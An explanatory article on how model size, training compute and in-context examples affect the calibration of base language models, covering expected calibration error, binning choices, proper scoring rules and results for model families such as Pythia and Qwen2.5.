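# How model size, training compute and in-context examples change the calibration of base language models

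## What is measured, and what is varied?

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. Developers usually go on to turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Post-training can change these probabilities considerably, so measuring the base model isolates the effect of pretraining.

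A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% probability should be correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the usual way of checking calibration to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920.

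Calibration also bears on honesty, because a model's probabilities can indicate what it knows only if they match how often it is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) treat calibration as one part of honesty, along with truthfulness, self-knowledge and other parts. They argue that if a model can be asked whether it knows a given answer, and its replies are calibrated, then it has some knowledge of its own knowledge. They also acknowledge that their tests do not separate what is true from what people say, because pretraining is a form of imitation of human writing.

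### How to read a confidence from a base model

Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its top answer. A base model assigns probabilities to individual tokens, but an answer may contain many tokens, so researchers need a rule for turning token probabilities into a probability for the whole answer.

The simplest rule for measuring confidence uses multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Kadavath and colleagues give the model the question, then the choices labelled (A), (B), (C), then the word "Answer:", and read the probability it assigns to each letter. If "B" gets 0.7, "A" 0.2 and "C" 0.1, the model's answer is B and its confidence is 0.7. If the model had to write out the answer in full, the probability of one answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither probability alone would measure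 how strongly the model favours Washington. The same team also uses a True/False version, in which the prompt proposes one answer and the probability of the "True" option is the confidence in it.

Open-ended questions have no multiple-choice letters whose probabilities could serve as the model's confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) instead samples several answers to the same question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A second, stronger language model then reduces each answer to a short standard form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are grouped together. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, so if 7 out of 10 answers are Paris, it is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if these shares match how often its answers are right. This is separate from calibration on single tokens,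 and Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model may be calibrated for one way of grouping its outputs and not for another.

Calibration can be measured on ordinary text, without questions. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) pick a random position in a document and count the model's top token as right if it matches the token there. A model can be well calibrated on this test and poorly calibrated on exam questions, or the reverse, so to say that a model is calibrated, you also have to specify the task.

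### Calibration and resolution

Written as a formula, the condition is

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration can be measured on the top answer alone. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), a large study of image classifiers, calls this top-label calibration and notes that it is weaker than the full condition, which requires the whole set of probabilities to match the frequencies. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the full condition to next tokens. Among all the contexts where the model gave exactly the same set of probabilities, a token with 70% probability must turn up 70% of the time.

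A model can be perfectly calibrated and have learned almost nothing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token in the language. Similarly, a model could assign a probability of 0.25 to each of the four answer letters on every multiple-choice question. If the correct answers are evenly distributed over the letters, it is right 25% of the time with 25% confidence, which is perfect calibration by any measure.

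Such a model lacks resolution, the degree to which its confidence separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines calibration and resolution and can be split into the two. Comparisons across model sizes need to report accuracy alongside calibration error, because a small model may have a low error only because it is rarely confident.

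### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

A finite test has too few answers at any exact confidence, such as 0.7312, to measure how often they are right. Researchers therefore usually sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the average confidence and accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Zhu and colleagues warn that the plain diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few answers.

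The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The sum runs over the bins, n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. The best possible value is zero.

A model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.5 and it gets 20 right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The diagram has one point below the diagonal at 0.9 and one on it at 0.5. This detail can't be recovered from the ECE, because a model whose confidence is off by 0.09 everywhere, in either direction, would have the same ECE.

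### Choices that move the number

The formula leaves several decisions open, and studies of language models have made them differently.

One choice in measuring calibration error is where to put the bin boundaries. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, while equal-count (or "equal-mass") bins each hold the same number of answers. Equal-width bins work poorly when confidences cluster. On a four-option exam, if probabilities are normalized over the options, the top option always gets at least 0.25. With ten equal-width bins, the lowest two therefore stay empty, and a strong model will put most of its answers in the highest. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated classifiers with known calibration error and compared the results of different estimators with the true values. Equal-count bins gave consistently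 more accurate estimates.

The number of bins also affects the ECE. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin, so coarse bins can hide error. Suppose the model in the example above had got 26 of the 40 less confident answers right, an accuracy of 0.65. It would then be overconfident by 0.15 in one group and underconfident by 0.15 in the other, for an ECE of 0.15. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.74 and the accuracy 0.71, for an ECE of 0.03.

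Fine bins inflate the ECE because each one holds few answers, so its accuracy is partly luck. If a bin holds 20 answers, all with 0.5 confidence, from a model that is right half the time, the observed accuracy will miss 0.5 by about 0.09 on average. With 2,000 answers, the average miss shrinks to about 0.009. Since the ECE counts every miss as positive, misses in opposite directions don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. Roelofs and colleagues found that this inflation is worst for perfectly calibrated models. In their simulations, it took more than 10,000 answers to detect a miscalibration of 2%, and with fewer than 500 answers only a miscalibration above 10% could be detected reliably. Those figures come from a squared version of the error and an artificial spread of confidences, so they are only a guide to the order of magnitude, but they are still a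 good reason to be wary of calibration errors for single small tasks.

The inflation also depends on the model's accuracy, which is a more serious problem when comparing models of different sizes. Minderer and colleagues plotted calibration error against classification error for a family of image models of different sizes and training lengths, after correcting each model's general over- or underconfidence. The points fell close to a straight line, but whether it sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. The measured accuracy in a bin is noisiest near 50%, and the inflation is smaller for models whose confidence tracks which answers they get right. A model that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy can therefore appear better calibrated only because of how the error is estimated. Below 50%, the noise grows as accuracy rises, so a model that climbs from 25% to 50% on a four-option exam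 may look slightly worse calibrated than it is. Small improvements in ECE between models of very different accuracy are therefore weak evidence of better calibration unless they persist with different bins.

A three-option question yields three probabilities, and researchers can compare all of them with the outcomes or only the highest. Kadavath and colleagues include all the options in their calibration charts but only the top one in their ECE, following the convention in the literature. A chart and an ECE from the same paper can therefore describe different sets of predictions. Kadavath and colleagues note that using only the top option makes the ECE larger than including all of them would. The likely reason is that most options on most questions are wrong and get a low probability, which leaves little room for a gap between the probability and how often the option is correct.

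Some studies square the gaps, average them and take the square root (the root-mean-square, or RMS, calibration error), which gives large gaps more weight. In the first worked example, the RMS error is about 0.12 instead of 0.09. Kadavath and colleagues think this measure has the sounder theoretical basis, but they report it mainly in an appendix because few others use it.

Another, more radical option is to stop using bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran object that the ECE can jump when a model hardly changes. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right on half of them, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence moves to 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones, the model is always right at one level and never at the other, and the exact ECE rises to about 0.5. Their alternative, SmoothECE, takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer, averages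 it with those of answers with similar confidence using a bell-shaped weight, and then adds up the absolute gaps. The method sets the width of the bell equal to the error it reports. On one set of predictions, they show a binned ECE of 0.161 and a SmoothECE of 0.138. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a metric with a similar name uses a fixed width of 0.01 and smooths a different quantity, so two "smooth ECE" figures are not necessarily comparable.

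| Study | How it groups answers | What enters the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | 10 equal-count bins | top option (charts: all options) |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 equal-width bins | top answer or token |
| Minderer and colleagues (images) | 100 equal-count bins | top label |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | no bins (SmoothECE) | largest group of sampled answers |

Because methods vary so much between studies, an ECE of 0.05 in one and 0.08 in another is very weak evidence about which model is better calibrated. Trends within a study are safer evidence because the method stays fixed.

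### Parameters, pretraining compute and examples in the prompt

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count is what people mean by a model's size. Pretraining compute is the amount of arithmetic that went into training. A customary approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to adjust the parameters.

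Size and compute are easy to confuse, because developers of a model family often train every member on the same number of tokens. Kadavath and colleagues gave each of their four models 850 billion. The approximation then yields the following:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 850 billion | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1,063 |
| 3 billion | 850 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 283 |
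| 12 billion | 850 billion | 6.1 × 10²² | 71 |
| 52 billion | 850 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 16 |

From top to bottom, parameters and compute both grow by a factor of 65. A graph of calibration against size is therefore also a graph of calibration against compute, and such a series cannot separate their effects. The last column shows that the smallest model has had far more training relative to its size than the largest, so the models also differ in how far along they are in training.

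To separate the effects of model size and training compute, one has to either vary the training while holding size fixed or compare models trained with the same compute but different numbers of parameters and tokens. Pythia, an open family of base models with saved checkpoints, makes the first approach possible. Minderer and colleagues separated two training variables in image models. When they varied the number of pretraining images and kept the number of training steps constant, calibration did not change significantly. When they kept the number of images constant and trained for longer, the models became more accurate but less well calibrated. They fine-tuned these models on labelled images before testing them, so the result does not transfer to base language models. It does show that training on more data and training for longer can affect calibration differently.

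In-context examples are solved questions placed in the prompt before the question to be answered. They involve no training, so the model's parameters don't change. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a few-shot prompt has a few, and a k-shot prompt has k. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, put 5 examples before each question of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Kadavath and colleagues draw the in-context examples at random from the test itself. For BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of test tasks, they draw from the same task as the question, but for MMLU they draw from the whole exam regardless of subject, so a chemistry question may follow five solved questions on law. Those examples can teach the model little about chemistry, but they do show it that a single letter should follow the word "Answer:". A comparison between 0-shot and 5-shot prompts therefore measures the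 effect of the format together with that of any information the examples give about the task.

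## Why would predicting text produce calibrated probabilities, and should size matter?

Pretraining never compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, but there is a reason to expect calibration, because the loss it lowers is smallest on average when the model's probabilities are the true ones. This log loss, the only thing training lowers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token at each position in the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

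### Log loss is lowest at the true probability

Suppose an answer is right with probability q and the model gives it probability p. The expected loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and setting its derivative to zero gives p = q. A loss that is lowest at the true probability is a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If a model earned p points when an answer was right and 1 − p points when it was wrong, its best policy for an answer with a 60% chance would be to claim 100%.

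The result also holds for a choice among thousands of tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that log loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they are identical. The constant is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove.

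Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Its average loss on whether the top answer is right is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696 nats per question. If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall by about 0.023 nats, to 0.673. The reduction is the same however the model divides the remaining probability among the other answers, as long as it scales them all up in proportion. Accuracy stays at 60% because the top answer doesn't change.

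The reduction in loss from correcting a model's confidence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 61% confident and right 60% of the time could reduce its loss by only 0.0002 nats, so training gives a much stronger incentive to correct large miscalibrations than small ones.

### Calibration without perfect prediction

A model that matched the true probabilities everywhere would be calibrated, but no real model matches them everywhere. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that reaching the lowest loss possible for a restricted type of model does not guarantee calibration.

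Their counterexample is logistic regression, which converts a number x into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Half the data belong to class 0, with x evenly distributed between −3 and 1, and half to class 1, with x evenly distributed between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally common, so the true probability of class 1 is 50%. An S-curve can't stay flat at 50% across that range and then jump to 0% or 100% at the edges. Just below x = 1, the best-fitting curve gives class 1 a probability of about 80% instead of 50%. A constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher log loss than the best-fitting curve, so training moves away from it.

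Changing the fitted curve's output to 0.5 wherever it is just under 0.8 would improve it, but logistic regression cannot express that correction. The correction depends only on the predicted probability. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its expected loss. The proof considers all the cases where the predicted probability is v. If the outcome occurs with frequency v in those cases, no replacement for v does better, because the loss is proper. If it occurs with some other frequency, replacing v with that frequency lowers the loss.

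A neural network can't express every possible correction, so the same team also proves a version for gentle ones, in which the size of the change varies only gradually with the predicted probability. Let G be the largest saving in squared error that gentle corrections offer, and let E be the smooth calibration error, a measure similar to the ECE that uses no bins. Then

E² ≤ G ≤ 2E.

For example, if no gentle correction lowers the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. The predictor may still be far from the best possible one.

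### From yes-or-no predictions to written answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this reasoning to language models that answer in free text. They define a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that fall in the largest group. Their argument depends on three claims, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss | proved |
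| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | assumed; proofs exist for weaker versions |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write | proved that it is easy to represent; conjectured that it is easy to learn |

The adjustments in the proved equivalence multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Lowering a confidence of 70% to 60%, for example, takes a factor of about 0.64. The theorem holds for any language model, however it was trained. A more general version shows that a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments can barely reduce its loss.

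The case for calibration assumes that pretraining leaves no easy reduction in loss unused. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a few extra layers could make a gentle correction to a network's predictions, so a well-trained deep network should already include any such correction that would noticeably lower its loss. They prove this for an idealized kind of training that minimizes squared error plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity. If a correction adds at most one unit, it could reduce the trained model's squared error by at most λ, and the calibration error is at most √λ. Actual pretraining uses gradient descent, for which they offer only a conjecture that they call informal and speculative. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument about multiplying the probabilities of all the likelier responses by a single factor. If a factor other than 1 would lower the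 loss, training has not reached a local minimum. This argument, too, applies only to models flexible enough to approximate the rescaling.

The remaining claim deals with a difficulty specific to language models. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin the adjustment before the answer has appeared. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to "What is the capital of France?" amount to Paris, and the share should be 60%. The model then has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

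1 − g + 0.64g,

where g is the chance that the answer will turn out to be Paris if that token comes next, and rescale. An opening "Paris" has a g of 1, so its factor is 0.64. An opening "Rome" has a g near 0 and a factor near 1. If an opening "It's" leaves the chance of Paris at 70%, its factor is 0.75, which is also the average over all tokens. Its probability therefore stays the same after rescaling, and the correction falls on the tokens that follow.

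Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit on top of the model can do this if it has access to the values of g, but they don't prove that training would find the circuit. The values of g concern only what the model is going to answer, so a model can make them available without having learned the capital of France.

Together, the claims imply that a base model should be calibrated on a type of question if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. This applies only to its confidence in the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues say that calibrating the whole set of probabilities would require a family of adjustments too large to learn. They add that to be calibrated on several types of question at once, the model must also be able to distinguish the types. Otherwise it could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, with no easy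 way to correct either.

### What the argument implies for size

None of the three claims involves the number of parameters. If a small model answers 1,000 questions with 40% confidence and gets 400 right, while a large one answers them with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, both are perfectly calibrated. Their log losses on whether the top answer is right are 0.67 and 0.33 nats, so the large model is the much better predictor, but neither could lower its loss just by changing its confidence. A small model can therefore be calibrated if its confidence matches its lower accuracy. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered directly.

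Size could still matter indirectly. A small model may be bad at predicting its own answers. It also has less capacity, and a correction that lowers the loss by a few thousandths of a nat competes with larger gains from learning more facts and grammar. If so, calibration should improve with size until the model is large enough to make the corrections, then level off. This prediction is an inference from the argument, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not derive it.

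### A test on Qwen2.5

If a model is miscalibrated, a defender of the theory could always say that the correction was not "easily learned". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured learnability separately, in five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset in three styles: a bare answer, a full sentence, and a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

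The researchers sampled 50 responses to every question and reduced each to its final answer. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce those final answers directly from the question. The adapter was trained to match the distribution of the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the test needed no answer key. For chain-of-thought responses, it was trained to give the final answer without the reasoning. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the adapter's distribution and the model's on 2,000 held-out questions, and compared it with the model's calibration error.

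Across the 15 combinations of model and style, those with a small gap also had a small calibration error. The chain-of-thought runs and the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences had both a large gap and a large error. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence comes from only one model family and one set of questions, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between chain-of-thought and direct answers. In this experiment, only the 0.5-billion-parameter model's result suggests that small size can cause a failure through the proposed mechanism, and that model was not an outlier when it gave bare answers.

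Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses with log loss, and a version trained on preferences between responses, which does not use a proper loss. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. All three have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

### Why image classifiers suggested the opposite

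Image classifiers also train on log loss, and the best-known study of their calibration found that larger networks were less well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. When the researchers varied depth and width separately, ECE grew substantially with each, though they did not claim causation.

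Guo and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to training that continues after a network classifies almost every training image correctly. From then on, the network can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010 nats, and a larger network can do this for more of the images. The network still misclassifies some new images, but now with very high confidence. In one training run, the log loss on test images rose while the share of test images it got wrong fell from 29% to 27%.

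Minderer and colleagues revisited the question with 180 models from 16 families. Several newer families, including the Vision Transformer, were highly accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, the larger models still had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary test images, but in one family the larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. On artificially corrupted images, the larger models in most families were better calibrated.

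The differences between sizes were small. In the BiT family, one smaller model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. A larger model had an ECE of 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Differences this small may reflect only the choice of bins. Longer pretraining also raised calibration error slightly, as noted in the previous section.

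Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture matters more than size or the amount of pretraining, while Błasiok and colleagues emphasize the amount of data. The two explanations are compatible, even though the flat figures for BiT seem to conflict with the second. Those figures were measured after temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a single number chosen on held-out images. This removes general overconfidence, which is what we would expect too little data to cause.

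### Repeated passes and a single pass

Low loss on the training data produces calibration on the training data. Whether that calibration carries over to new data depends on how differently the model behaves on the new data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) tested this with pictures of cars and trucks from a set of several million synthetic images. Some networks made 100 passes over the same 10,000 images, while others saw a million images once each.

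A Vision Transformer trained on repeated images was well calibrated early on, with an ECE below 0.05 while it still got more than 20% of the test images wrong. As training continued, its calibration error went to zero on the training images but rose on the test images until it was close to its classification error there. With fresh images, the calibration error stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of accuracies. In these experiments, the difference in calibration error between training and test data never exceeded the difference in classification error, though Carrell and colleagues note that this rule isn't universal. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports an image classifier whose calibration error fell almost to zero on training data but remained high on test data.

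Language models can show the same pattern when they train on a small labelled set. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5 and RoBERTa on tasks such as classifying topics and judging sentiment. The models' confidence, even in wrong answers, kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. So the difference between images and text can't fully explain why the image results differ from those for base models.

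Pretraining is closer to the condition with fresh images. A base model typically sees most of its text only once or a few times, so its loss on the next batch is nearly the same as its loss on unseen text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves. Guo's result is therefore weak evidence about base models under ordinary pretraining. It would be more relevant if developers repeated the same text many times, because a large model can memorize more of it.

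### Where the argument gives no guarantee

The equivalence between calibration and loss holds for one distribution of questions at a time, and pretraining lowers the loss only on text like the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that ordinary trivia and maths questions are similar enough to a substantial part of that data. They do not expect this to be true of TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common human misconceptions. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, a model can match the text perfectly by giving the mistake a high probability.

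Long reasoning breaks the condition that a model can predict its answer in advance. Reasoning is useful because it reaches answers the model could not have given immediately, which is also why the model cannot predict beforehand how its answers will be distributed. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. If the right answer appears in 60% of the samples for every question and the wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer is nearly always right, but the confidence is only 60%.

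Calibration also weakens over long stretches of ordinary text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) report in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that earlier work found a model's uncertainty per token grows as it writes more, so it no longer matches the model's loss on human text. They prove that a correction can reduce this uncertainty without raising the log loss, if some method can predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already proved that fitting one-parameter corrections can both bring the uncertainty closer to the right level and improve the model. Pretraining had evidently not made these improvements, which fits the argument of Nakkiran and colleagues only if such corrections are hard to learn.

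## Does size improve calibration on ordinary text?

Ordinary text should be the easiest test of a base model's calibration, because pretraining trains the model to predict it. Calibration can be tested on text a person wrote, with the model predicting each token from the person's preceding words. Even tiny models are close to calibrated on this test, so greater size can improve little. Calibration can also be tested on text the model writes itself, where each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. Models become too uncertain as they generate more text, and on prose, greater size does little to fix this.

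### Predicting human text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested several families of base models on 96 web documents from an August 2026 crawl, a date chosen to make it less likely that the models had trained on them. They had each model predict up to 960 tokens per document and computed the ECE of the top token with 15 equal-width bins.

| Family | Models | Sizes | ECE, lowest to highest (percentage points) |
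|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.436 to 1.642 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.566 to 1.329 |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 5 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 0.626 to 0.912 |

Even the worst of these models has an average gap between confidence and accuracy of less than 2 percentage points (an ECE below 0.02). Some of that gap is sampling noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.4 points with about 92,000 predictions spread evenly over 15 bins. This test therefore can't distinguish the best Pythia model from a perfectly calibrated one.

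For Qwen2.5, the researchers report differences between particular sizes as well as the overall range, and these show that almost all of the improvement happens by 14 billion parameters. The error falls by 0.689 points from the 0.5-billion to the 14-billion model (95% interval 0.319 to 0.911), but by only 0.074 points from 14 to 72 billion, with an interval that includes zero. The total drop of 0.764 points equals the gap between the family's highest and lowest errors, apart from rounding, so the smallest model must have the highest error, 1.33 points, and the largest the lowest, 0.57. The 14-billion model's error is about 0.64.

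In Qwen3, the error falls by 0.247 points from the smallest model to the largest. The family's highest and lowest errors differ by more than that, 0.286 points, so the error must rise in at least one step between sizes. The gap between these two figures is small enough to be noise. The overall drop could be noise too, since its interval includes zero.

### A closer look at Pythia

For Pythia, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the ECE only as a range, but a second test they ran offers an indirect view of each size. They left the model as it was and fitted a simple curve with two parameters that converts its confidence in the top token into a corrected confidence. They fitted the curve on half of the documents, measured how much it lowered the log loss on the other half, and then swapped the halves. A model whose confidence already matches its accuracy gains nothing from such a correction. They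 measured the gains in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, which makes models with different vocabularies comparable. (A bit is about 0.69 nats, and a byte is roughly one character.)

| Model | Gain from correcting top-token confidence (thousandths of a bit per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 0.226 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.004 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.150 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.310 |
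| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.007 |

In Qwen2.5, the gain and the ECE shrink together. In Pythia, the gain rises with nearly every increase in model size from 160 million parameters upward. If the ECE also rises with the gain, larger Pythia models are probably slightly worse calibrated on their top token, with the 12-billion-parameter model the worst of the ten and the 160-million-parameter model among the best.

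In the Delphi family, the gain falls from 0.133 at 447 million parameters to slightly below zero at 9.7 billion, but the developers also trained the larger models on far more text. DataDecide, whose models range from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, shows no clear trend. So next-token ECE does not fall steadily with size. It falls in some families and probably rises in one, and the changes are tiny in all of them.

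### Why so little room is left

Making Pythia larger lowers its log loss on these documents far more than correcting the smallest model's confidence does. The loss falls by about 0.575 bits per byte, from about 1.28 at 14 million parameters to about 0.705 at 12 billion. Correcting the 14-million-parameter model's top-token confidence lowers its loss by 0.0002 bits per byte.

The model in the previous section that was 70% confident and right 60% of the time could have reduced its loss by 0.023 nats per answer by lowering its confidence. That comes to about 0.007 bits per byte at Pythia's average token length. The smallest Pythia model has about a thirtieth of that left to gain, so training can reduce its loss very little by adjusting its confidence further.

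Even a 14-million-parameter model can get this close to perfect calibration. It may be unable to predict which name comes next in a sentence, but it can learn that names are hard to predict and spread its probability accordingly. Training exercised this skill in every Pythia model on each of about 300 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues also tested Pythia on factual and exam questions, but the models had no such training for those, so calibration there is a separate question.

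### Less likely tokens

Top-token ECE measures calibration only for the token the model considers most likely. *Full-ECE* (2024) argues that every token's probability matters, because a model generating text samples from the whole distribution. The two-parameter correction has the same limitation as top-token ECE, because it scales the probabilities of all the other tokens up or down together and can't detect errors in how probability is divided among them.

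Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also fitted more flexible corrections, including a small neural network that adjusts every probability using the full set. By this measure, size does seem to help at first. The network saved between 1.6 and 2.0 thousandths of a bit per byte for the four Pythia models up to 160 million parameters. For the six models from 410 million upward, it saved between 0.35 and 0.65 thousandths, and the saving did not fall steadily with size. Small models are thus less well calibrated on the tokens below the top one, and most of that extra error is gone by 410 million parameters. This pattern would fit calibration improving until a model is large enough to make the easy corrections, then levelling off. Even so, no correction saved as much as 0.34% of the log loss in any of the 45 public models tested.

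The same researchers point out that substantial error may remain even when a correction reduces the loss only slightly, because the correction may have failed to learn. They had only 140 documents to fit corrections for vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more, and an earlier version with a larger network and without those restraints made the loss of some Pythia models much worse.

They had a better chance with a family of tiny models they had trained. These models predict one byte at a time, so each prediction has only 256 possible outcomes, and the test text was over two million bytes long. The correction saved between 7 and 9 thousandths of a bit per byte for models with 0.8 million parameters, and less than 0.4 thousandths for models with 170 million.

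This family also allows a comparison that most do not, because each size was trained on several amounts of text. Three of the models saw similar amounts:

| Parameters | Training text (bytes) | Gain from correction (thousandths of a bit per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 222 million | 7.2 |
| 2.7 million | 188 million | 3.5 |
| 6.3 million | 157 million | 1.4 |

The larger models were better calibrated despite having seen slightly less text, so at this very small scale the improvement comes at least partly from size rather than more data. However, the larger models also used more compute.

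A model can also be well calibrated on average but wrong in particular contexts. Suppose it gives its top token a probability of 0.6 in two contexts, and people would write that token 40% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The model is calibrated over the two together, but its probability is too high in the first and too low in the second. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) looks for such errors using English passages for which many people each supplied a next word. The probabilities from GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT matched the spread of human answers poorly. The paper also advises against relying on ECE where several continuations are plausible, as they usually are in ordinary text. The three models differ in training as well as size, so the results don't show whether size helps.

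### From human text to the model's own

When a model generates text, there is no human text to compare each token against, but researchers can still ask whether the model is as uncertain as it should be. They usually measure uncertainty with entropy, the log loss that the model expects on its own next token. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and 0.69 nats if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each.

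Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that if a model is fully calibrated on human text, its average entropy there equals its log loss there. The loss it expects is the loss it gets. Cao and colleagues ask whether the equality survives when the model continues from its own output. They call a model entropy calibrated if

average of −ln p(token) over the model's own text = average of −ln p(token) over human text,

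where p is the model's probability in both cases. The left side is the entropy of its generations, the right side is its log loss, and the entropy calibration error is the difference between them.

Suppose a model's log loss on human stories is 2.3 nats per token and its entropy while writing stories is 2.8. These values correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 10 and about 16 equally likely tokens. The error is the difference, 0.5 nats per token. The model's entropy is too high, which means it spreads its probability too widely and is underconfident. People usually worry about language models being overconfident.

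This condition is weaker than the calibration in earlier sections. Cao and colleagues derive it from top-answer calibration by replacing the right-or-wrong score with log loss and dropping the requirement that expectation and outcome match at each confidence level. Only the overall averages have to match, so a model can meet the condition even if it is too certain in some passages and too uncertain in others.

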